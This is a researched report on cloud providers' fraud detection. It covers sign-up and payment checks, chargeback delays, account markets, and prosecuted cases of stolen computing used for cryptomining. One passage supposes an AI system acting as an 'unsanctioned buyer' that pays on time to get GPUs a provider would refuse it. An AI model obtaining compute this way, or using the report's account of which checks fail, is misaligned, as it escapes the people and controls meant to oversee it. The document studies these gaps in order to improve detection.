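# How well cloud providers detect fraudulent accounts and illicit use of computing power

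## What cloud fraud is and who is supposed to catch it

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over the internet. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure own data centres and charge customers to run programs there, often without any staff speaking to the customer. Most customers are ordinary businesses, developers and students, but some sign up with a false name or a stolen card, some never intend to pay, and some get into other people's accounts. The provider's abuse team is responsible for catching them, using staff and software to look for fraud and prohibited use and suspend accounts. Other people also have reasons to look, and how hard anyone looks depends a good deal on who pays for the fraud.

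### From account to bill

To rent a machine, a customer opens an account and attaches a payment method, normally a card. Google Cloud asks even free trial users for one, and in some countries it also verifies a bank account. Its stated reasons include verifying identity and reducing fraud. It then places a temporary hold of $0 to $1 on the card, which shows that the card works but not that the person using it is the person named on it.

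A new account can't rent much at first. Providers set a quota, which limits how many machines or GPUs an account may run. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that do many calculations in parallel. They are used heavily for AI and for some kinds of cryptocurrency mining.) AWS counts its quotas in virtual processors, per account and per region. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a starting quota of five virtual processors for ordinary machines and zero for GPU machines, though the defaults may differ elsewhere. AWS reviews every request for a higher quota on EC2, its machine-rental service. It also raises quotas automatically as an account's usage grows.

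Within the quota, the customer starts virtual machines, each of which uses a share of a physical computer but behaves like a separate one. The provider charges for the time they run. AWS charges by the second, with a minimum of one minute.

Cloud customers usually pay after they use a service. This arrangement, called deferred billing, makes the provider a lender in a small way. According to Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle*, Google charges some accounts monthly and others whenever their balance reaches a threshold. That threshold might start at $100, and Google raises it for accounts in good standing. If costs rise very quickly, the charge can exceed the threshold because billing lags behind usage. Cost details typically appear within a day but sometimes take longer, and the same delay holds up budget alerts and anomaly detection. Customers with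 invoiced billing have even longer to pay. On 30-day terms, a customer might pay in early May for a machine it ran on March 1. AWS also bills monthly, though its customer agreement lets it bill more often when it reasonably suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment.

Google takes payment in advance for some use of its Gemini AI models and stops the service when the customer's credit runs out. Prepayment removes most of the risk that a customer will not pay, but it does not verify who the customer is.

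### Who loses money, and who therefore looks

A fraudulent account is a cloud account opened under a false or stolen identity, or with no intention to pay. The provider bears the loss because it has already supplied the machines by the time the payment fails. If the card was stolen, the payment may go through at first, but the provider loses the money when the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank reverses the payment (a chargeback). Abuse teams therefore have a strong reason to look for these accounts.

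Free-trial abuse means opening many accounts to collect the free computing time that comes with each. Google's trial carries $300 of credit over 90 days, and AWS (2025) offers new customers up to $200. A single trial costs the provider little and may bring in a paying customer, but the provider loses money when one person opens thousands. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022), by Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, puts the provider's cost at $15 a month for each free account on the software-development platform GitHub and $7 to $10 on similar services. Here too, the provider bears the loss and looks for the abuse, at least at first. In Dark Reading's *Cryptojacking, Freejacking Compromise Cloud Infrastructure*, Morin adds that honest users could eventually pay through higher prices or lose access to free trials.

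When an intruder hijacks a genuine customer's account, the customer gets the bill and so has a more urgent reason than the provider to detect the abuse. Microsoft's security team has seen attacks that ran up more than $300,000 in fees for the organisations they hit. The team considers hijacking harder to identify than free-trial abuse, because the intruder works from a legitimate user's account and can pass off new machines as the customer's own. If the customer pays, the provider has sold its machines at the normal price, though it still has a reputation to protect and may face a dispute over the bill. Microsoft addresses much of its advice on spotting these attacks to customers' administrators.

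A reseller buys cloud or AI access and sells it on, so the provider does not see the final user. Much of this trade is legitimate. Microsoft, for example, sells Azure through partner companies. Its contract makes the partners who bill customers financially responsible for those customers' fraudulent purchases and unpaid bills, so those partners have to watch for fraud. Microsoft provides security alerts to help, but warns that they do not detect every type of fraud or misuse.

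A reseller may also pay its own bill on time but pass access to someone the provider would have turned away. Nobody in that chain loses money. The provider may still have legal, contractual or reputational reasons to care, but it won't find out through an unpaid bill.

### Why mining fills the record

Cryptomining is the most common use of stolen cloud capacity in the published cases. Miners earn new coins from a cryptocurrency network by running huge numbers of calculations in competition with each other. Microsoft's security team says that mining in the cloud is not financially viable for someone who pays for the computing power, which is why miners turn to free trials and hijacked accounts.

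*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang 2022), a report from Sysdig, compares what illicit miners earn with what their victims are billed. Sysdig's researchers tested many configurations of AWS machines and found a median cost of about $11,000 to mine one coin of Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace. More powerful machines did not lower the cost much, since their price rose roughly in step with their speed. The researchers then traced about 40 coins to wallets of TeamTNT, a criminal group that may be a single person. At prices from around April 2022, those coins were worth about $8,100, while the victims' bills came to an estimated $430,000, or about $53 for every dollar earned.

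The total is probably too low, because Sysdig is unlikely to have found every wallet. The ratio is more reliable, since it depends only on the price of the coin and the cost of mining it. With cloud prices and mining difficulty unchanged, Monero would have had to be worth about fifty times as much for a paying customer to break even. These figures are several years old and coin prices are volatile, but an ordinary rise in the market would not change the conclusion.

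The gap between the provider's costs and the miner's earnings looks even larger on free accounts. Morin estimated that mining one Monero coin this way would cost a provider more than $100,000. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* put the coin's price at roughly $150 at the time. In a more detailed estimate, Morin calculated that a miner would use several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 of GitHub's resources to earn $137.

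The Monero estimate is hypothetical, because PurpleUrchin, the operation whose discovery prompted it, was mining lesser-known coins. It also values the free machines at the price GitHub would charge a paying user. Running a machine that might otherwise have stood idle costs GitHub less than that, perhaps much less. Even if the true cost were only a tenth of the estimate, GitHub would still spend about $75 for each dollar the miner made, and the miner would pay none of it.

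In a smaller experiment for *A Floating Battleground*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues installed a common mining program on their own cloud machine. Processor use rose from an average of 13% to 100%, the web service on the machine became sluggish or unusable, and the monthly cost went from about $20 to $130. That is a small loss for one machine, but miners need many machines to earn much, which pushes them to automate and to take whatever capacity an account allows.

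Mining earns less per victim than other crimes, but a miner doesn't have to find a buyer for stolen data or negotiate a ransom. Fuentes and colleagues note that even a few hours of access can be profitable, and Lang points to the lower risk of police attention. Monero can also be mined effectively on ordinary processors, which matters because most cloud machines have no GPU. Intruders do take GPUs when they can get them. In Microsoft's comparison, based on mining rates from February 2023, Nvidia's A100 GPU mined one currency about seven times as fast as the cheaper T4.

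Mining may also dominate the published cases because it is easy to detect, and those cases include only what people caught. It keeps processors at full load and often connects to well-known mining services. Lang reports that mining was the most common outcome of the cloud break-ins Sysdig saw in 2022, but concedes that espionage may have been going on unnoticed.

### Detection built around people who do not pay

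If mining loses money for anyone who pays for the computing power, a mining program on a rented machine is decent evidence that somebody else is paying. Providers' rules reflect this. The AWS service terms, as reproduced by the terms tracker ConductAtlas, forbid customers to mine cryptocurrency. Google forbids it during the free trial. In 2022, Microsoft banned mining without prior approval, and SiliconANGLE (2022) reported a spokesperson's explanation that mining often goes together with fraud and unauthorised use of customers' resources. Under the older free-tier terms of AWS (2025), the company may suspend a customer who mines on a free offer or start charging them the standard rate.

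Detection developed around the same concern. A card check, a small starting quota and an alert on sudden spending all limit how much a customer can consume without paying, or at someone else's expense. Much of routine detection is therefore a form of credit control, and it works best on people who behave like bad debtors. Providers also look for other problems. The AWS agreement, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, allows immediate suspension of an account that poses a security risk to third parties, even if the account owes nothing.

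A provider has roughly six chances to notice something, in the order in which they usually arise:

1. **Sign-up.** The provider sees a name, contact details and a payment method, and can compare them with accounts it already has. It has no behaviour to go on yet.
2. **Payment.** A card may fail its test charge, or the customer may keep changing cards. This is also where the provider decides how much credit to extend.
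3. **Quota request.** Someone asks for more machines, or for GPUs. Microsoft's investigators treat unexpected quota increases as one of the first signals of a hijacked account, and have seen them up to a month before the intruder started any machines.
4. **Running workload.** Processors sit at full load, machines appear in regions the customer has never used, or traffic flows to a mining service.
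5. **Outside complaint.** A cardholder finds an unfamiliar charge, or a customer opens a shocking bill. AWS has a help page for people with a charge from an account they can't identify, which suggests asking relatives, colleagues and contractors whether they opened it.
6. **Unpaid bill.** By now the computing is over and the provider is working out its loss.

Two measures would show how well detection works. The ban rate is the number of suspended accounts as a share of a stated total, such as sign-ups or active accounts. The detection lag is the time between the start of illicit use and its discovery by the provider or the victim. A high ban rate is hard to interpret alone because it could result from good detection or from a large number of fraudulent sign-ups. A provider that discovers most fraud through unpaid bills may also have a reasonable ban rate but a very long lag.

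All six points work best against someone trying to avoid paying. They leave open the case of an unsanctioned buyer, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that obtains compute the provider would refuse to sell if it knew who or what the buyer was. If such a buyer wants GPUs for AI work, pays every invoice on time and never mines cryptocurrency, what would reveal it, and how long would that take?

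## Screening sign-ups and free trials

A new account has no behaviour to judge, so sign-up checks are meant only to make it slow or expensive for one person to open many accounts. How well they deter someone depends on how much the accounts are worth to that person.

### What each check catches

The simplest check is an email with a link to click. It takes an honest user a minute and catches people who give an address they don't control, but it barely slows down someone who wants a thousand accounts. Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar of the security firm Bishop Fox demonstrated this at the Black Hat conference in August 2014. Peters reports in *CloudBot* (2014) that they automated the sign-up process and opened 1,000 accounts at about 150 services, which gave them more than a terabyte of free storage. Two-thirds of the services they looked at relied on email confirmation alone. The two-thirds figure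 is now twelve years old, and it may never have applied to the largest providers, because the pair targeted small companies, startups and resellers of bigger clouds.

Many services add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software. It stops crude scripts but slightly inconveniences legitimate users. Some businesses pay workers to solve these puzzles in bulk, so a correct answer may show only that a human was involved at some point. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a paper that models the cost of holding many false identities, uses older prices that Thomas and colleagues published for Google accounts. Workers solved a thousand puzzles for $0.70, and a thousand email accounts cost $5. Together, the CAPTCHA and email checks added little more than half a cent to the cost of an account.

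For a phone check, in which the provider texts a code to the customer's number, sellers charged $140 for a thousand codes, or 14 cents each, about 25 times the price of the puzzle and the email account combined. The check also shuts out honest people who have no number of their own or won't share it. Abusers who pass it often use one number for many accounts. In the Google data, groups of five or more accounts with a shared number contained 58% of the abusive accounts. A stricter limit on accounts per number would have affected most of that abuse, along with some families and small offices.

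Asking for a credit card is a bigger step. GitLab is a platform where developers store code and run automated jobs, partly on GitLab's own machines. Its *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS* announced that from May 17, 2021 new free users would need a valid credit card to use those machines. Cryptocurrency mining had raised GitLab's costs, slowed the service for other users and kept its staff working around the clock. GitLab called the measure "imperfect" but expected it to reduce the abuse.

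Card validation reduced mining on GitLab for a while. By early September, according to GitLab's internal proposal *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, mining was rising again because some miners were using the same card to validate many accounts. Staff couldn't see which accounts shared a card, so they couldn't use one bad account to find the others. The proposed fix was to store details such as the card's type and last four digits, which would take one engineer about a month.

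A card's type and last four digits are a weak way to identify it. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, so among a million cards of one type, about a hundred would share any given ending. Automatically blocking accounts on a match alone would shut out many innocent people. A match would be much more useful when combined with other evidence, such as several accounts running the same mining program.

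The card requirement also put off honest users. One person wrote on GitLab's forum that they wouldn't try the service if they had to give a card before knowing whether they wanted it. They suggested 60 free minutes a month for unverified users and 400 for those with a card. That seems a sensible compromise, since it lets people try the product while limiting how much free computing time each unverified account can use.

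Providers can also examine the device and network behind a sign-up. *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), by the domain-tracking company DomainTools, recommends looking for forms completed impossibly fast and for batches of accounts with identical hardware details. It also suggests limiting sign-ups from known proxy networks, which hide where a connection comes from. Honest people can trigger these signals too. For example, thirty students who register during the same lesson share a network and may all have the same model of laptop.

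### PurpleUrchin

PurpleUrchin, the mining operation behind the estimates of what free accounts cost providers, is the most detailed public case of sign-up checks failing at scale. Sysdig, an outside party, discovered it when its software flagged odd behaviour in a container image (a packaged program ready to run) on Docker Hub, a public library of such images. Morin's report of October 25, 2022 listed more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku (a platform that runs customers' applications) and 900 on Buddy, a smaller development service.

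Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 250 GB of containers and access logs from the PurpleUrchin operation. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* attributes the operation to a South African group and counts more than 130,000 accounts on various platforms, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Sysdig had seen about 2% as many Heroku accounts. If each of the 100,723 ran for just one month, the cost would be between $700,000 and $1 million at the prices paying customers are charged, based on Morin's estimate of $7 to $10 per free account.

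At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts every minute. Unit 42 counted roughly 29,000 accounts outside Heroku, which the group could have created at that rate in four to seven days. Either the group kept up that rate only briefly or the count is far too low. Unit 42 says its GitHub figures are incomplete, so both may be partly true.

The peak came the month after Sysdig published its findings, so publicity did not stop the operation. Heroku was closing its free plans that November, which may have led the group to move its effort to GitHub. Unit 42 doesn't make that connection and thinks the group chose GitHub because opening accounts there was easier.

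Several checks failed here. The group's software got through the bot tests, although Unit 42 did not measure how often. Registrations came through networks around the world, which Morin says made them hard to connect. But most of the GitHub usernames on Morin's list combine the words "web", "app" and "linux" with long strings of eights, sevens and fours. Someone who saw the whole list would suspect a single owner, though one such name alone would only look odd. The clue disappeared when the group later switched to random names for its code repositories.

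How long did all this take to come to light? The usual answer is about 38 months, but it depends on where the clock starts:

| Starting point | Time until Sysdig's report |
|---|---|
| Earliest traces of the group's activity, August 2019 | About 38 months |
| Unit 42's estimate of when operations began, early 2020 | 31 to 33 months |
| Security certificate for one of the group's websites, November 17, 2020 | 23 months |
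| Earliest Heroku use in Unit 42's account, November 2021 | 11 months |

Unit 42 has only medium confidence in the early 2020 date, which it bases on the group's website certificates, and the one certificate it presents dates from November 2020. The August 2019 traces show that the group was active then, but not that it was already opening accounts on a large scale. For Heroku, which had most of the known accounts, 11 months is the better-supported minimum.

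All four figures measure the time until outsiders described the operation publicly. The providers may have noticed parts of it much sooner. Heroku had already announced the end of its free plans when Sysdig's report appeared, citing the "extraordinary amount of effort" its teams were spending on fraud and abuse. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had also worked out that tens of thousands of its free accounts belonged to one group.

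The biggest unknown is how many accounts the providers had already closed. Unit 42's total comes from the group's records of accounts it created, including any that a provider closed within an hour. A high total might be a sign of good detection, since a group that keeps losing accounts has to keep opening more. Morin saw GitHub repositories that lasted only a day or two, and some disappeared while the researchers watched. She could not tell whether GitHub had removed them or the group had deleted them after using up the free allowance. GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours, so the repositories would normally be short-lived even if GitHub had detected nothing.

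The abuse was also harder to detect because almost nobody was in a position to complain. Computer Weekly's *Cyber gang abused free trials to exploit public cloud CPU resources* reports Sysdig's view that the group may have escaped notice because it wasn't breaking into genuine accounts or doing much harm to legitimate users. Some accounts left unpaid bills, but one of the largest that Unit 42 found was only $190. A provider would see many small losses, each of which might look like an ordinary customer's failure to pay.

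### Ending the free tier

Providers that can't keep abusers out of a free service can scale it back or close it. Some did this well before PurpleUrchin. By the time Ragan and Salazar tested their sign-up script in 2014, some services had disabled their free trials, and one explained that it suspected abuse by criminal hackers.

Heroku went further. On October 26, 2022, it began deleting accounts that had been inactive for over a year, and it set November 28 as the date to stop offering free plans and start shutting down free applications and databases. The cheapest plan for running an application would then cost $7 a month. Fraud was probably not the only reason. In the same announcement, Heroku said it wanted to focus on customers who were betting "projects, careers, and businesses" on the platform, and even honest free users bring in no revenue. But Heroku also said that abuse was tying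 up its product, engineering and security teams, which it would hardly have needed to admit if it only wanted an excuse for a commercial decision.

Many honest users lost a service they had relied on when Heroku ended its free plan. RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022) describes how educators and students had used the plan for years, and how much it had helped small hobby projects. Heroku promised a programme for students and nonprofits, along with credits for selected open-source projects, but those users would now have to qualify for what they could previously just start using.

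Closing the free tier removes the free computing that attracts abusers, but it doesn't identify them. A miner will usually leave rather than pay, but someone who wants the computing for another purpose can pay the $7. Starting quotas similarly restrict access to GPUs. If a new account's GPU quota is zero, as in AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, someone who opens a hundred accounts still gets no GPUs until AWS grants an increase.

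### The market in ready-made accounts

People who want many accounts can buy them. The largest known supplier of fake Microsoft accounts was a group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime*, the group created about 750 million accounts for sale and made millions of dollars. Even if it made $10 million, that would be little more than one cent per account. The group also sold ways to get past other companies' bot tests. It operated openly, with instruction videos and customer support.

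Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes how fake Outlook and Hotmail accounts flooded the free trials of one of Microsoft's major customers in March 2023, causing outages. The customer responded by refusing all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which must have turned away many real people. The fake accounts were consumer email accounts, not Azure accounts, but most cloud sign-ups begin with an email address.

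Microsoft obtained a court order on December 7, 2023 and seized the group's websites. Sign-up traffic then fell by about 60%. Microsoft notes that this drop closely matches the share of sign-ups (60% or more) that it or its partners had identified as abusive after sign-up and suspended.

If those numbers are right, most new accounts were fake and had passed the sign-up checks, since Microsoft suspended them only afterwards. The later review also seems to have worked fairly well. If it had missed a large part of the group's fake accounts, traffic should have dropped by noticeably more than the share Microsoft was suspending. But Microsoft doesn't say what period either figure covers or how long the fake accounts stayed active, and spammers may need an account for only a few hours. The group later came back with a new website, which Microsoft went to court to seize the following July.

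For current prices, the best source is Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study in the journal *Science* of the market in text-message verification. Its authors tracked what sellers charged for a code that would verify a fake account on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages for the year to July 2025:

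| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attributed the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. When they tested codes for fake US Facebook accounts, those from one large seller worked 21% of the time and those from another more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because many platforms now recognise and block numbers from business phone services. The phone check still catches many of the cheapest numbers.

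The costs of verification are trivial for some buyers but not for the poorest miners, although Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, calls them "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post. On Morin's figures for GitHub, each free account would earn a miner about two cents a month, so a 10-cent British verification code would take five months to pay for itself. Miners can lower the cost by sharing one number among several accounts, which is another reason for providers to limit how many accounts a number can verify.

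A Google Cloud trial comes with $300 of credit. At Sysdig's ratio of $53 of computing to $1 of cryptocurrency, mining with that credit would yield a little under $6. An American code at 26 cents leaves most of this as profit, while a Japanese one takes nearly all of it. For someone who wants the computing itself, for instance to run AI software, the credit is worth up to $300, and even the Japanese code costs less than 2% of that. These figures are rough because the code prices are averages over many platforms and Google also asks for a card. Still, a check that costs enough to make mining unprofitable can be a negligible expense for someone with a more valuable use for the computing.

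Complete cloud accounts cost much more than codes. DomainTools found a website offering AWS accounts at $30, $45 and $70 and claiming more than 2,500 sales. The tiers may reflect different amounts of credit or different quotas. DomainTools doesn't report buying anything to test the seller's claims. If people do pay these prices, they must want more than to mine with the free credit, because AWS's maximum of $200 would produce less than $4 of coins. They may plan to run up bills they won't pay, or want an account that isn't in their own name. The survey also found a shop selling accounts for AI products, including ChatGPT and Grok.

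Older accounts sell for more because they attract less suspicion. One seller in the survey asked $9 for a new Twitter account and $20 for an old one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024), a study of 38,000 accounts listed for sale, found that 30% of those sold dated from before 2020. The platforms had acted on only 19.7% of the accounts the researchers identified as fraudulent. Social media companies face different problems from cloud providers, but these sales show that a clean sign-up several years ago is poor evidence of who controls an account today. DomainTools advises abuse teams to watch for accounts that do nothing for months and then suddenly become very active.

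### Growth and the cost of turning people away

DomainTools argues that providers don't make sign-up harder because of growth targets. Product teams, it says, want more users, see checks as an obstacle and usually win the argument against the abuse team. This is plausible, and eWEEK's *How to Prevent Automated Cloud Fraud* notes that cloud providers offer free trials to attract new users. But DomainTools argues mainly from incentives. It gives no example of a cloud provider whose product managers overruled its abuse team, and no measurement of how much fraud resulted.

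Weak checks can also make financial sense without any such pressure. A customer on Heroku's $7 plan pays $84 a year. If an abused free account costs $7 to $10 a month, as Morin estimates, losing that customer costs about as much as letting one abuser stay for 8 to 12 months. A provider that catches most abusers within days could therefore let in dozens of them for each honest customer it keeps and still be better off financially, especially since Morin's figures are list prices rather than the provider's own costs.

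This calculation includes only the provider's own losses. When fake Outlook accounts overwhelmed another company's trials, that company suffered the outages, and honest Outlook users were locked out of its service. A provider would tend to check too little if other people bear much of the damage, even if it had no interest in growth. Growth targets may make the problem worse.

Ragan and Salazar proposed keeping sign-up easy most of the time and adding checks only when something unusual happens. If a service normally gets 100 registrations a day and then receives 1,000 in ten minutes, it can demand more proof until the surge ends. This spares most honest customers the extra checks. It would probably have exposed PurpleUrchin quickly on a small platform, but a few extra accounts a minute might not stand out on one as large as GitHub. The method also wouldn't catch someone who needs only one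 account and is willing to give a working phone number and card.

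## Checking payment and extending credit

A person can pass every sign-up check with a working card and still never pay, and the provider may not find out for months. The provider can lose little on a new account with a small quota. In two criminal cases, though, providers had granted large quotas and agreed to be paid later, and each fraudster used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

### What a card check confirms

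When a customer enters a card, the provider's bank asks the card network to identify the bank that issued it. The network then checks the card's security details, as Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) explains, and the issuing bank approves or declines the charge. This step, called authorisation, takes seconds. An approval shows that the card isn't blocked and has enough credit or funds for the amount requested. But approving $1 at sign-up doesn't commit the bank to approving a $50,000 charge a month later.

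Visa (2024) advises online merchants to add further checks, such as asking for the card's security code, comparing the billing address with the one the bank holds, or using Visa Secure, a service that authenticates the payment. Checking the code and address does little to stop a thief who has the victim's full details. Visa Secure helps the merchant more, because the merchant can contest a fraud claim by showing that the payment used the service.

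### The months before a dispute

A stolen card can keep working until its owner or the bank notices. Visa cardholders have 120 days from the transaction to dispute a fraudulent charge, according to O'Neill's *Visa Chargeback Time Limits* (2026). *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*, a guide from the payment processor Elavon, lists the same limit for unauthorised Mastercard charges. The payments site PayCompass also gives 120 days for American Express, but warns that card companies start counting from different points. A 540-day limit applies to some purchases that the seller delivers late, but not to ordinary card fraud.

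Billing in arrears adds to the delay. Suppose someone starts running machines on March 1 with a stolen Visa card, and the provider charges the card on April 1. The cardholder can dispute that charge until July 30, five months after the machines started running. By then the provider could have sent three more monthly bills and supplied most of July's computing.

Most people whose card is stolen would spot a large charge on their next statement, and once they report the theft, the provider's next charge should fail. Google sometimes charges an account as soon as its balance reaches a threshold, which helps because a new account that suddenly uses a lot of computing soon produces a charge that the cardholder can see. Raising the threshold or deferring the bill delays that warning.

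When cardholders do notice, they usually don't tell the provider. *Chargebacks* (2026), a Mastercard-sponsored report by the research company Javelin, found that consumers went straight to their bank in 75% of disputes. In most cases of suspected fraud, the merchant hears nothing until the chargeback arrives. The merchant then has 30 days to respond, but O'Neill notes that the companies between the merchant and the bank use up part of that time, often leaving five to ten days.

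The provider will probably lose the dispute. According to O'Neill, merchants win 20% to 30% of disputes. Her employer, Chargebacks911, sells help with disputes and so benefits if merchants find them daunting, but Javelin likewise found that consumers win nine out of ten. The provider also can't use one of Visa's defences for a new account. That defence requires two earlier payments that the bank never reported as fraud and that have matching details, such as the same device. Those payments must have settled at least 120 days before the dispute, so a three-month-old account can't have any.

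Merchants told Javelin that handling each chargeback cost them another $128 on average, including $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs. If a stolen card paid for $50 of computing, handling the chargeback could cost the provider more than the fraud did. Providers therefore have good reason to stop small frauds early, but also reason not to spend much time investigating each one afterwards.

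### What providers disclose about their losses

Cloud providers publish very little about what fraud costs them. In its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), DigitalOcean, which rents machines mainly to smaller technology companies, lists its ability to "control fraudulent registrations and usage" among the things that could make its results vary. The same risk item mentions bad debt and a shortage of data centre capacity, but gives no dollar figure. The three problems are connected because a customer who never pays also occupies machines that the company could have rented to someone else.

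Even a figure for bad debt would not show how much providers lose to fraud, because it would normally include honest customers who went bankrupt or forgot to update a card. It might also leave out free-trial abuse, which produces no unpaid bill. Javelin puts chargebacks across all kinds of business at $34 billion in 2025. Elavon reports that its category for unauthorised payments with manually entered card details made up 41% of its Mastercard chargebacks in 2024. Neither source reports cloud computing separately, so the clearest public figures for what individual fraudsters took come from prosecutions.

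### Ho Jun Jia

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, obtained about $5.4 million of computing from AWS and Google. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files*, he forged US driving licences for users of a dark web forum in 2017 in exchange for the personal data of 70 people, including Marc Merrill, who co-founded the video game company Riot Games.

Ho took control of Merrill's online American Express account and opened an AWS account in Merrill's name. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reported from Ho's sentencing that he used the card at least 40 times between November 2017 and January 2018 to buy about $5.2 million of AWS services. He also obtained about $250,000 of services from Google in Merrill's name. He used the services to mine Ether, a cryptocurrency.

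Merrill's name probably helped Ho as much as the card did. Threatpost, summarising the US indictment, reported that the victim was already a large AWS customer and that Ho exploited this standing. He also allegedly invented another person to correspond with AWS. In *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington alleges that Ho tricked providers into approving more computing power and deferred billing, and that he was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by volume of data usage.

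US prosecutors allege that the victim's own financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. The Star's report that the providers later refunded Merrill's payments supports this allegation. At a company that already spent heavily on AWS, one more invoice might not have looked odd, and AWS would have had good reason to think the customer was reliable.

At some point Ho failed to pay a $1.8 million bill but persuaded AWS to keep the service running. AWS repeatedly emailed "Merrill" for payment without success, and suspended the account in January 2018. Ho had set up an email account to impersonate Merrill, so the emails probably went to Ho.

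The Singaporean and American accounts differ slightly on dates:

| | Singapore police | US prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Mining operation | November 2017 to March 2018 | October 2017 to February 2018 |
| Unpaid computing | $5.4 million | More than $5 million |
| Arrest | September 24, 2019 | September 26, 2019 |

These differences hardly affect the arithmetic, since both periods last at most 151 days. If Ho used $5.4 million of computing over that time, he averaged about $36,000 a day. His rate at AWS was higher, at more than $56,000 a day if $5.2 million is spread over the 92 days from the start of November to the end of January. At that rate, the unpaid $1.8 million bill represents about a month's use, and each extra week AWS spent chasing payment would have cost it nearly $400,000 at list prices.

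Ho pleaded guilty in Singapore to 12 charges, including cheating and unauthorised access to computer material, and received a ten-year prison sentence in June 2022. The conviction doesn't establish the claims that appear only in the US indictment, including that AWS agreed to defer billing, that the victim's staff made payments, and that Ho was briefly among AWS's largest customers.

Ho kept mining for at least some weeks after losing the AWS account, on either version of the dates. The Star also reports that he later tried AWS again under the name of another man, Harold Borland, and obtained $21 of computing. That was far less than he got using Merrill's identity. AWS may have caught him almost immediately, or he may have given up.

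Singapore police were investigating from March 2019, 14 months after the suspension, and arrested Ho six months later, after tracing one of his user IDs to his social media accounts. The 20 months between suspension and arrest were mostly the time it took to identify and reach the person behind the account. AWS had suspended his account within roughly two to four months after the fraud began.

### Charles Parks

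From January to August 2021, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, registered accounts with two providers under various names and through his own companies, including one named MultiMillionaire LLC. In *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York accused him of obtaining more than $3.5 million worth of computing and mining nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency.

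Prosecutors have never named the providers. The Register reported that the indictment attributes $2.58 million of the loss to one, identified as "Subsidiary 1", and $969,731 to the other. Together, the losses average a little under $15,000 a day over eight months. Parks allegedly asked for powerful machines suited to mining and launched tens of thousands of them during the scheme.

Like Ho, Parks needed the providers to agree to this. He told one of them that he was building a global online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. Prosecutors said in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* that neither the company nor the students existed. The providers gave him higher limits and let him pay later. Prosecutors repeated their account of these concessions in *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking”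 Case*, which draws on facts presented at his plea hearing in December 2024 as well as court filings, so the evidence for them goes beyond the indictment.

The providers asked Parks about his unusual data usage and growing unpaid balances, and he deflected their questions. SecurityWeek says instead that he did not answer. An abuse team would find a customer who invents plausible answers harder to judge than one who goes silent. None of the published accounts include the correspondence.

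Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, reports, based on the indictment, that Parks set up five accounts at one provider. Twice, he allegedly started using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity".

If all five accounts were at Subsidiary 1, as The Register's report suggests, they used an average of about $516,000 worth of services each, though the amounts may have varied widely. Still, a new account normally starts with a small quota, so either the provider raised his limits again after suspending him, or he had other accounts ready whose limits it had already raised. In both cases, the provider had decided that one account was fraudulent without finding his other accounts.

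GitLab had the same weakness with shared cards. Parks used different names and email addresses, but some of the addresses were at his own companies' domains. It isn't public whether the replacement accounts shared a domain, a card or anything else with the suspended ones. If they did, the provider could have found the connection by searching its own records. Otherwise, it would have had to rely on behaviour, such as a new customer immediately requesting the same unusual machines as the one it had just removed.

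Police arrested Parks on April 13, 2024, about 32 months after the scheme ended. In September 2022, he had bragged on YouTube about a "really nice crypto script" that had earned him enough to stop working for the year. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 Judge Eric Komitee sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Parks also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. The cash was about 14% of what the providers had lost at list prices, though the judge had not yet set restitution. The Singapore judge noted that Ho had repaid his victims nothing.

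### Mining with GPUs and borrowed credit

Parks and Ho both mined much more cryptocurrency per dollar of computing than the miners in Sysdig's Monero estimate, whose victims paid $53 for every dollar the miners earned. Parks used about $3.60 of computing per dollar mined, and Ho used about S$3 per Singapore dollar mined. Ho sold 203 of his 1,468 Ether for about S$350,000. At that price, all of it would have been worth about S$2.5 million, and The Star values the computing he used at S$7.5 million.

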